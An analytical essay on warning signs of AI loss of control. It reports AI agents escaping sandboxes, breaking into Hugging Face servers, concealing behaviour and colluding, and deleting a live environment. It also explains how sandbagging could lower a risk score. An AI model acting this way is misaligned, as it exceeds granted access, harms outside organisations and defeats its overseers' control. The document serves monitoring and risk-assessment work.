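Between July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its AI agents had left a *sandbox*, a closed environment for testing or training. These cases are a good test of the scale because the facts are fairly well known.

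*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. It was instructed to post the results of one task only on Slack, but it got past the sandbox's restrictions and also posted them in a public software repository. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

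A day later, OpenAI acknowledged its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' normal safety restrictions to test their hacking skills, and that the models took what they needed to solve the test from Hugging Face's production servers.

OpenAI published a longer account in late August. Some agents had tried to conceal their behaviour and collaborated with others, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

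In the next escape, on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to train offline reached the internet and sent at least 20 queries to another organisation's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, a human reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet*. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company had upgraded its security after the Hugging Face attack, but the upgrades were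 insufficient.

The Institute for Security and Technology itself graded the July incidents on 6 August, together with similar ones involving Anthropic's models and tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts them at Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from testing into production and the incidents all pointed to unauthorised resource acquisition. The February table requires only one of these conditions, but the August analysis requires both.

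Level 2 is also hard to reconcile with the conditions for Level 3, which include two or more indicators in the same system. The Institute found two in the Hugging Face case alone, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. In one of the British tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The Institute matched that case to three indicators, which is one of the conditions for Level 4.

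Level 1 seems too low, although one could argue for it because OpenAI's models were in tests or training when they escaped. In the table, "production" could refer to either the system that acts or the system it reaches, and the intrusion reached Hugging Face servers that were in real use.

The evidence fits Level 3 best. Several indicators occurred together in July, and a newer model succeeded where earlier ones had stopped trying. The September escape was milder, but it repeated the pattern after OpenAI had tried to fix the problem.

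Level 4 is also defensible, because the August report described concealment and some of the consequences are measurable. Fortune reported in September, for example, that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's agents also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that no non-public information appeared to have been disclosed. On balance, Verma's question about reversibility favours Level 3, because people regained control each time. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

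Even so, a careful analyst could defend any level from 2 to 4, depending on how they read the table. The Institute assigned Level 2 before OpenAI disclosed the concealment or the September escape. Those disclosures may explain part of the difference from the Institute's rating, but the two-indicator condition already applied in August.

The indicators can also have innocent causes. OpenAI disclosed in August that an outside testing company had told OpenAI's models they had no internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected them. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and a model took the site for part of the exercise. Anthropic found a similar mistake when it reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. Six runs, or about one in 23,500, had contributed to unauthorised access to real organisations. In one of the six, human error explains how the model got online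 but does not fully excuse its actions. The model's written reasoning had recognised that its next step would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, before concluding that the environment was staged.

### Twelve traces visible from outside

The Institute's indicators mostly require access to a system or to a developer's account of it. *Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, examines what outsiders could see without either. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, weapons non-proliferation, cybersecurity and human rights investigations. They kept the interviews anonymous so that people who would not normally share their analysis could speak freely.

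The researchers used two threat models. In the first, a "power-seeking agent" escapes from its environment and gathers resources on its own. In June they thought that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities this requires, but were quickly getting closer. In the second, "institutional compromise", an organisation deliberately installs an AI agent that then goes beyond its intended limits. The researchers considered this the nearer danger because it needs no new capability. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and responded by deleting and rebuilding the live environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

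They identified 12 observable traces and rated each one for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would help detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User-reported transcripts of manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| 2. Doing far more than a task requires, or using great skill for a trivial goal | High | High |
| 3. Network traffic to the companies that run AI models for others | Medium | High |
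| 4. Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| 5. Unexpected external connections, or copies spreading across infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| 6. Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings that suggest an institution is drifting | High | Medium |
| 7. Activity in public software repositories and signs of unapproved AI use | High | Medium |
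| 8. Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| 9. Information on suppliers' security and supply chains before deployment | Medium | Medium |
| 10. Statistical fingerprints of an agent's infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| 11. Unusual chains of decisions, such as acting independently or taking routes a person would not | Medium | Medium |
| 12. Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low (easily mimicked) |

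Network traffic comes closest to being a sign that an escaped agent must produce. An agent that depends on a frontier model has to run it somewhere, and a few cloud companies provide most of the places to do so. The researchers call this the most reliable structural detection point currently available. But ordinary AI products send the same kind of traffic all day, so detecting it is only weak evidence of danger. An agent that runs a model on its own hardware may not produce this traffic, and the researchers accept that outsiders can see much less of such agents.

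The interviewees thought the second trace was among the most useful. OpenAI's incidents fit it well, since breaking into a company to solve a test is an extreme use of skill for a small goal. A harmless assistant can also overdo things, for example by rewriting a whole document when asked for one correction. Great skill at a trivial task is probably the more informative part of this trace, although it will become less informative as ordinary models improve.

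The July incidents also show how easily outsiders can misread visible evidence. OpenAI's model left its sandbox to post its results in the public repository, where anyone could see them. Other participants in the same benchmark could not tell from the post that the model had left its sandbox. They treated the post as a useful contribution, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

Hugging Face's own records were much more informative, showing an average of nearly three actions a minute, around the clock, for four and a half days. This pattern matches the twelfth trace, the only one rated low in value, but an outside observer would not have had those records.

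Access is a problem for the whole list. The researchers prioritize looking for unexpected connections between systems and say that open-source methods are enough for this, but in their table they rate its feasibility as low without regulatory access. They also acknowledge that many of the most revealing traces are private, and that open-source intelligence alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

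The researchers suggest no way to combine the 12 traces into an overall score, and none of the traces is a sign of safety. They describe their frameworks as exploratory and say they have not validated them against real incidents "because none have been confirmed". Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion less than a month after the paper appeared. People regained control, so it was not a full loss of control under the definition used here, but records of the intrusion could still be used for a first test of several traces.

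### Three factors multiplied together

The third list replaces most of this judgement with measurement. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that loss of control requires a motive, the capability to cause harm and weak monitoring, and divides these three factors into 13 aspects.

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the assigned task; self-preservation; power-seeking; bias in favour of AI; sycophancy, or seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety |
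| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy; cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation; sandbagging, or hiding its abilities; deception; persuasion; sabotage of controls |

Huang and colleagues measure the aspects with 29 tasks, drawn mostly from existing benchmarks. They combine the results into a score for each factor and multiply the three scores. If a model scores 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average is 0.57 but the product is only 0.064. Multiplying keeps the total low if any one factor is nearly absent, so sycophancy in a weak chatbot does not trigger an alarm.

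The researchers then tested whether the score predicts failure. They wrote 20 scenarios, each combining one aspect from each factor, and made 20 versions of each, for 400 test cases. The scenarios included sabotaging rival agents and pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to work obediently. A model failed a case if it achieved the harmful objective and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not detect this when reviewing the record afterwards.

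Across 13 models from eight companies, the correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few models, a standard calculation gives a wide 95 percent confidence interval, roughly 0.54 to 0.95. For individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57. The score therefore ranks models by their overall tendency to fail better than it predicts which scenarios they will fail in.

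OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed relatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in monitoring evasion. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reason at length before answering were more capable than those that do not, but also showed stronger misaligned motives. A checklist of capabilities alone would not have revealed either finding.

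The test is less independent than the correlation suggests, because the researchers built the scenarios from the same aspects that make up the score. A model that does well on separate tests of hacking and deception will probably do well on a scenario that requires both. This is useful, since the separate tests are cheaper, but it does not show that the score predicts real incidents. Huang and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and point out that nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. The 13 models do not include GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, or the later Astra models.

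It is also doubtful that harm requires all three factors. The Amazon outage needed no hidden motive, only a bad decision by an agent with enough access. The September escape did not depend on evading the monitor. A reviewer saw the alert within three minutes, but the agent still had more than two hours online. Under this study's rules, the escape would not count as a failure because the monitor caught it. A score that covers only the model does not measure how quickly people can act on an alert.

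Averaging within a factor can hide danger too. A model might score 0.9 for cyberattack, 0.6 for autonomy and 0.3 for chemical and biological threats, which averages 0.6, even though its skill at cyberattack alone might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Huang and colleagues partly address this by scoring a particular scenario only on the aspects relevant to it.

Of the three lists, only theirs has a clear way to lower the alarm. They found that training aimed at a model's particular weaknesses, along with better monitoring, reduced failures while preserving its general usefulness. But a model can also lower its score by deliberately underperforming. If it hides its abilities so that its measured capability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the evasion tests do not detect this, its total score drops by three quarters while the danger stays the same.

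## Weighing an ambiguous sign of a rare danger

An analyst with a good checklist knows what to look for, but not how worried to be when one item turns up. The KGB's catalogue gave its indicators no weights, and most of the new lists for AI have a similar gap. Probability theory fills part of this gap with a rule for how much a sign should change the estimated probability of danger. When the danger is rare, the resulting probability is often much lower than people expect.

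### How much one alarm means

The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is the probability of seeing it if the danger is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is absent. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the sign carries no information. A ratio of 10 is evidence for the danger, and a ratio of 0.1 is equally strong evidence against it.

The ratio alone does not give the probability of danger. The analyst also needs the *base rate*, which is how often the danger is present among the cases watched, before considering any sign. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds. If 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds are 1 to 999, because there is one dangerous model for every 999 harmless ones. The rule is then a single multiplication:

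odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the models a laboratory tests has a dangerous capability. The laboratory's detector raises an alarm for 90 percent of the dangerous models and 1 percent of the harmless ones. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90. It raises the odds that a model is dangerous from 1:999 to 90:999, which is a probability of about 8 percent.

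Counting gives the same answer. Among 100,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless models, so 90 of its 1,089 alarms are real.

The detector catches 90 percent of dangerous models, but only 8 percent of its alarms come from dangerous models. People who hear the first figure may mistake it for the chance that an alarm is right. An alarm is still valuable because it raises the probability that a model is dangerous more than eightyfold. Whether 8 percent is enough to delay a release depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

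A second sign can now make a large difference. If it has a ratio of 10 and is independent of the first, the odds become 900 to 999, or about 47 percent. *Independent* here means that, among harmless models, those that set off the first alarm are no more likely than the others to show the second sign, and that the same is true among dangerous models.

Catching more dangerous models would help much less. Even if the detector caught all of them, the ratio would rise only from 90 to 100, and an alarm would mean a 9 percent chance of danger. Cutting false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the chance to 47 percent. In general, if a sign appears in 1 percent of harmless cases, its ratio cannot exceed 100, because it can appear in at most 100 percent of dangerous cases. This limit is useful when a danger has never occurred. Nobody can measure how often the sign would accompany the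 danger, but analysts can estimate how often it appears without the danger, because harmless cases are plentiful.

### Alarms from the harmless majority

Computer security specialists faced this problem long before they began monitoring AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that records a million log entries a day. It has two intrusions a day, and each leaves ten entries, so 2 in every 100,000 entries come from an intruder. Axelsson assumed these figures because data on real attacks were scarce.

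If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70 percent of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58 percent. But if it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless entries, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real even if it caught every intrusion, which would make it close to useless for this network.

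Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. The best came close, but several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. In one large American evaluation, detection rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not increase, and Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. Similarly, an AI monitor's false alarm rate measured on last year's ordinary use may not hold once people start using agents for something new.

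Even an accurate monitor for AI could also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor had checked the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, caught all six that contributed to unauthorised access and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would have raised about 147 alarms, and only 4 percent of them would have been real.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines a similar problem with lie detectors. A polygraph measures bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research would justify. Examiners can set the test to fail people on weak responses or only on strong ones.

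| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Likelihood ratio of a failed test | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 51 | 5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the council's numbers. A failed test is about ten times stronger as evidence at the strict setting, but eight of the ten spies pass. The strict test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure of the test's worth, because passing everyone untested would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

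The National Research Council concluded that if agencies use polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors use imperfect tests this way when they can follow up with a more accurate one, but the council found no such test for spies. AI developers are better placed because they can rerun a suspect model, vary the conditions and read its records. But repeating the same test adds little if a flaw in the test caused the first alarm.

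### When separate offices hold the signs

Weak signs can add up to a strong warning, but only if someone sees them together. Suppose a company's security team, a government testing institute and an agency that collects incident reports each have one independent sign about the same model. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the base rate is again 1 in 1,000. Each office alone calculates odds of 10 to 999, or about 1 percent, and could reasonably take no action. Combining two of the signs gives about 9 percent, and combining all three gives odds of 1,000 to 999, or about 50 percent.

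A meeting would not fix this if each office reported only its conclusion and the chair took the average, because the result would still be 1 percent. The offices have to share their evidence, or at least the ratio each would assign to it, so that someone can multiply the ratios.

Before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, separate groups of American analysts each held part of the evidence. Shipping specialists had noticed Soviet freighters with large hatches riding high in the water, as if they carried something bulky but light. Officers who dealt with refugees and agents had reports of long trailers on Cuban roads. Aerial photo interpreters had found anti-aircraft missile sites, and an air defence analyst thought some resembled those protecting missile bases in the Soviet Union.

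None of these observations was strong evidence by itself. Freighters with large hatches also carried timber, and anti-aircraft missiles are defensive. Refugees had been reporting missiles in Cuba before there were any, so another such report deserved little weight. In a national estimate of 19 September, US intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles on the island, partly because it was not known to have stationed any outside its own territory. Analysts eventually connected the trailers with the pattern of anti-aircraft sites, which helped direct the reconnaissance flight that photographed the missiles on 14 October.

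This lesson is easy to exaggerate, because in hindsight the pieces that mattered stand out from the many that did not. But the difficulty recurs. In an introduction dated 2002, Grabo listed breakdowns of communication between collectors, analysts and agencies among the problems that had outlived the Cold War. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) also lists organisational barriers to sharing information, and describes the first clues of a sudden change as often "isolated, irregular, and ragged".

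In July 2026, similarly, Hugging Face held the record of the intrusion into its systems, while OpenAI knew which models it was testing.

### Signs with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only for independent signs. The general rule is to multiply the first ratio by the ratio of the second sign *among cases that already show the first*.

Treating related signs as independent can greatly overstate the chance of danger. In the main example, an alarm with a ratio of 90 gave an 8 percent chance of danger. Suppose a second test also raises an alarm, and that 50 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless models set it off, a ratio of 10. But both tests react to technical jargon, so 40 percent of the harmless models that set off the first alarm also set off the second. For dangerous models, the figure stays at 50 percent. Given the first alarm, the second therefore has a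 ratio of 50 divided by 40, or 1.25, and raises the chance of danger from 8 percent to 10 percent. An analyst who assumed the tests were independent would have reported 47 percent.

A long checklist makes the error worse. A single NATO alert could tick six items on the KGB's list. If each tick had a likelihood ratio of 3, an analyst who treated them as independent would multiply the ratios to get 729, which would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack to 42 percent. But if the alert made all six ticks certain, together they would be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance would be only 0.3 percent.

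Several reports copied from one original are an extreme case of the same problem. An adversary who knows which signs the analysts count can also produce some of them on purpose, which lowers those signs' likelihood ratios.

Dependence between two signs can make them stronger evidence together. Many harmless agents might request extra permissions, and many might delete old log files as part of a clean-up. But if harmless agents almost never do both in the same hour and dangerous ones often do, the pair should count for more than the two likelihood ratios multiplied together.

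Analysts will rarely know these probabilities exactly, but they can ask how surprising each new sign would be if the case were harmless and they already knew about the earlier signs. If the new sign would not be very surprising, it should hardly change the estimate. As a simple precaution, analysts can group signs that one event could produce and count each group once.

### Testing the analysts' own method

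Intelligence agencies teach a different way of weighing evidence, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

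The grid is useful because it makes analysts compare how well each fact fits every explanation. This comparison would have helped the KGB, and it is also the idea behind the likelihood ratio.

But the method includes no step for the base rate. In the main example, the alarm would count as consistent with a dangerous model and inconsistent with a harmless one. The method would therefore favor the conclusion that the model is dangerous, although the probability of that is only 8 percent.

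In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to training in it and let the others work as they liked. Every analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 pieces of evidence about the man, such as the language he spoke, with figures for how common each trait was in each tribe.

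Under Bayes' rule, the best answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent. The base rates mattered because the evidence alone favoured the Conda and Acanda tribes about equally, but Conda made up 30 percent of the population and Acanda only 5 percent.

Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. The trained group chose the right tribe 36 percent of the time and the untrained group 33 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random guessing would have scored 25 percent.

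Supporters of the method could reply that most of the trained analysts did not follow it. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each explanation, as the training required. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what training achieves in practice than of how well the method works when applied perfectly. Trained analysts did pay more attention to which evidence distinguished between the tribes, and 15 of them checked whether their conclusion depended on a particular assumption, compared with one in the other group. These habits did not make them noticeably more accurate.

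The task was also much tidier than real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues argued that a method that does not help with clean numbers is unlikely to help with murky ones. This is plausible but still a guess, because a grid might help more when the evidence is too messy to keep in one's head.

Other experiments have not shown that the method helps. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined probabilities from the same group of analysts. The trained analysts' probabilities were slightly less accurate and also less coherent, meaning that they were worse at following basic rules such as adding up to 100 percent. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested 227 people with evidence from sources of varying reliability and found that those who used the method were no more coherent than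 those who did not.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues tried the method on 191 law students who had to investigate a suspect. Students with and without the training showed little of the bias that the method is meant to correct. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and they gave similar ratings of guilt. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the grid.

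The most useful finding for a warning team is that the trained analysts rarely used the base rate. A form with fields for the base rate and for the probability of each sign with and without the danger would at least make the omission visible. Dhami and colleagues mention Bayesian reasoning as an alternative that might need software support, but their experiment did not test whether it makes analysts more accurate.

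### A danger that has never happened

These calculations require a base rate, but there is no past frequency to use because no AI system has yet caused deaths on the scale of tens of thousands. A precise figure would be false precision. Analysts still need a rough estimate, because any response to an alarm already assumes one: someone who dismisses it as probably nothing is treating the danger as rare, and someone who panics is treating it as common. Writing down a number lets others criticize that assumption.

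The base rate can also be a range. An analyst who cannot defend a rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be confident that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The table gives the resulting chance of danger for signs of different strength. The last column corresponds to the two independent signs in the main example.

| Base rate | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 90 | Ratio of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% |
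| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 48% | 90% |

With a ratio of 90, the chance of danger could be anywhere from 1 percent to 48 percent, depending on the base rate. Even that range may be enough to settle a decision. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1 percent chance of danger, analysts don't need to agree on the base rate first.

Analysts can narrow the range by breaking an unprecedented event into steps, some of which have precedents. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a group of up to five. Its model starts with the number of people who have enough education and money. It multiplies that number by the shares who could make a virus, would avoid being stopped and would attempt an attack, and then by the chance that an attack would spread.

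The evidence for these steps varies greatly in quality. American statistics on university degrees give a fair idea of how many people have the education. To estimate how long a would-be attacker would keep trying, Righetti used past bomb plots and other terrorist attacks as a *reference class*, a set of similar cases with a known record. As a rough check, the report compares the results with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The share of people who could succeed in the laboratory was much harder to estimate, because experts disagreed strongly about it.

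Righetti put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year (range 0.02 to 1.4 percent). If AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped attackers plan, and there were no new safeguards, the estimate rose to 1 percent (range 0.15 to 13 percent). The ranges are wide and overlap, but much of the uncertainty affects both estimates alike. For example, if fewer people want to start an epidemic than Righetti assumed, both figures fall. The roughly sevenfold increase may therefore be more reliable than either estimate alone.

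Six experts and five *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. This agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's model and may have stayed close to its numbers.

Expert forecasts are the other substitute for a base rate, and they are hard to check. According to Righetti, experts surveyed in 2005 put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years at 50 percent. A single outcome cannot prove a 50 percent forecast wrong. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to test. If the annual risk of an epidemic of this kind is 0.15 percent, the chance of a decade without one is 98.5 percent, and if the annual risk is 1 percent, the chance is 90 percent.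 A decade without an epidemic would therefore barely help distinguish between the two estimates.

### What one test result was worth

Forecasts can also measure the value of an indicator before the danger arrives. Researchers ask experts how likely the danger is, and then how likely it would be if the indicator appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports such a study with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

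The median expert gave 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent assuming that in early 2026 AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The odds rose about fivefold, so the experts treated the test result as having a likelihood ratio of about 5.

Such a large increase was possible only because the experts did not expect the result so soon. A person's overall estimate must average the risk with the capability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely the capability is. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5 percent with the capability and 0.3 percent overall can give the capability at most a 20 percent chance of arriving in time. This rule need not hold exactly for group medians, but most participants did expect AI to reach this level only after 2030.

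The experts were wrong by at least five years. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists in April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now closer to 1.5 percent than to 0.3 percent.

The size of the increase also depended on what precautions people took. In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and the median risk was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A ratio that holds without these precautions can therefore be far too high when they are in place.

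A later survey casts doubt on the factor of five. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 77 superforecasters and experts to a similar question, asked some months after o3 had passed the test. The definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, yet the median estimate was again 0.3 percent. This group may have been less worried to begin with, or people may have taken the test less seriously once a model had passed it. The two surveys are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

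The same forecasters predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit organisation. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. The results were 6.6 percent (about five people) for the internet group and 5.2 percent (about four) for the AI group. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it found no sign of the large benefit the forecasters had expected.

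Subject expertise did not guarantee accurate predictions. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, with a median of 40 percent for the AI group, compared with 16 percent for the superforecasters. The groups were too small to show that superforecasters are better at such predictions in general.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a trial in 2026 found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, and the median estimate was 0.7 percent. A striking success in the laboratory would therefore multiply these forecasters' original median of 0.3 percent by a little more than two, less than half the factor that the earlier experts had assigned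 to a written test.

AI matched virologists on written tests years earlier than most forecasters expected, but in the same year it helped novices in the laboratory much less than they expected. A written test is quicker and cheaper to run than a laboratory trial, so it is likely to provide the first warning, which may come well before the danger does.

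## Where to set the alarm threshold

A laboratory that estimates an 8 percent chance that a model is dangerous still has to decide whether to delay the release. For that it needs an *alarm threshold*, the strength of evidence at which it gives a warning or takes action. Lowering the threshold leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how fast the danger is growing.

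### One test, many possible thresholds

Signal detection theory describes the choice of threshold. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, partly for radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft or noise.

Suppose a laboratory gives every model a hacking test. Harmless models score 50 points on average and dangerous ones 70. In each group the scores form a bell curve, with about two thirds of the models within 10 points of the group's average. The curves overlap, so some harmless models outscore some dangerous ones, and no threshold separates the groups perfectly.

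| Alarm sounds at | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 60 points | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 70 points | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 80 points | 16% | 84% | 0.1% |

The laboratory can plot the share of dangerous models caught against the share of harmless models flagged at every possible threshold. The points form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from a threshold so high that the alarm never sounds to one so low that it always does. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve. To catch more dangerous models without flagging more harmless ones, the laboratory needs a better test.

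If the scores follow bell curves, the National Research Council's two polygraph settings lie on almost the same ROC curve. Switching to the strict setting therefore leads examiners to fail fewer people without making them better at telling spies from everyone else.

### What each mistake costs

The curve shows which combinations of mistakes are possible, but not which one to choose. For that, the laboratory has to compare costs. Let *p* be the probability of danger and *C* the cost of taking a measure needlessly. Let *L* be the net loss that the measure avoids when it is needed, after subtracting the cost of the measure itself. Acting gains *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average if

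p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that repeating a test and restricting access to the model for a few days causes a loss of 1 unit, but avoids a net loss of 99 units if the model is dangerous. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent. A long release delay causes a larger loss relative to the loss it avoids. If it avoids a net loss of only 4 units for each unit of loss it causes, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent.

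The alarm that implied an 8 percent chance of danger therefore justifies the repeated test but not the long delay. A second independent sign that raises the chance to 47 percent justifies both. At the 1 percent threshold, 99 out of 100 repeated tests would turn out to be unnecessary, but the policy's benefits would still equal its drawbacks on average.

The rule also shows whether a test is good enough for the decision it informs. If 1 in 1,000 models is dangerous, the repeated test requires a sign with a likelihood ratio of about 10, and the long delay requires one of about 250. On the hacking test, those ratios correspond to scores of just under 72 and just under 88. About 44 percent of dangerous models reach the first score, but only 4 percent reach the second. A laboratory that based long delays on this test alone would miss nearly every dangerous model. It would do better to use the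 hacking test to trigger a second, more accurate test and base the delay on both results.

The right threshold depends on whose losses count. A company that delays a release bears much of the cost, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the company counts only a tenth of the net loss in the cheap example, *L* falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. The 8 percent alarm would then fall below the company's threshold, even though acting on it would be better for society.

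Outsiders usually cannot check how a company has made this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all 12 companies below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions.

OpenAI's decision about Astra in August 2026 had a similar gap. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI acted because it could not rule this out. That standard is cautious but includes no probability, so someone who put the chance at 2 percent and someone who put it at 40 percent could both say they cannot rule it out.

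### If the loss would be catastrophic

One objection to this rule is that any alarm would justify action if the danger were great enough. If a pandemic or a loss of control would be a billion times worse than an unnecessary precaution, the threshold appears to be a probability of about one in a billion. Even a very weak sign would leave the probability above that.

But if 1 in 1,000 models is dangerous, each model's probability of being dangerous is far above a threshold of one in a billion before anyone tests it. The laboratory should then take the measure for every model, whether or not there is an alarm. This is a good argument for some permanent precautions, such as protecting all powerful models against theft, but not for reacting strongly to weak alarms.

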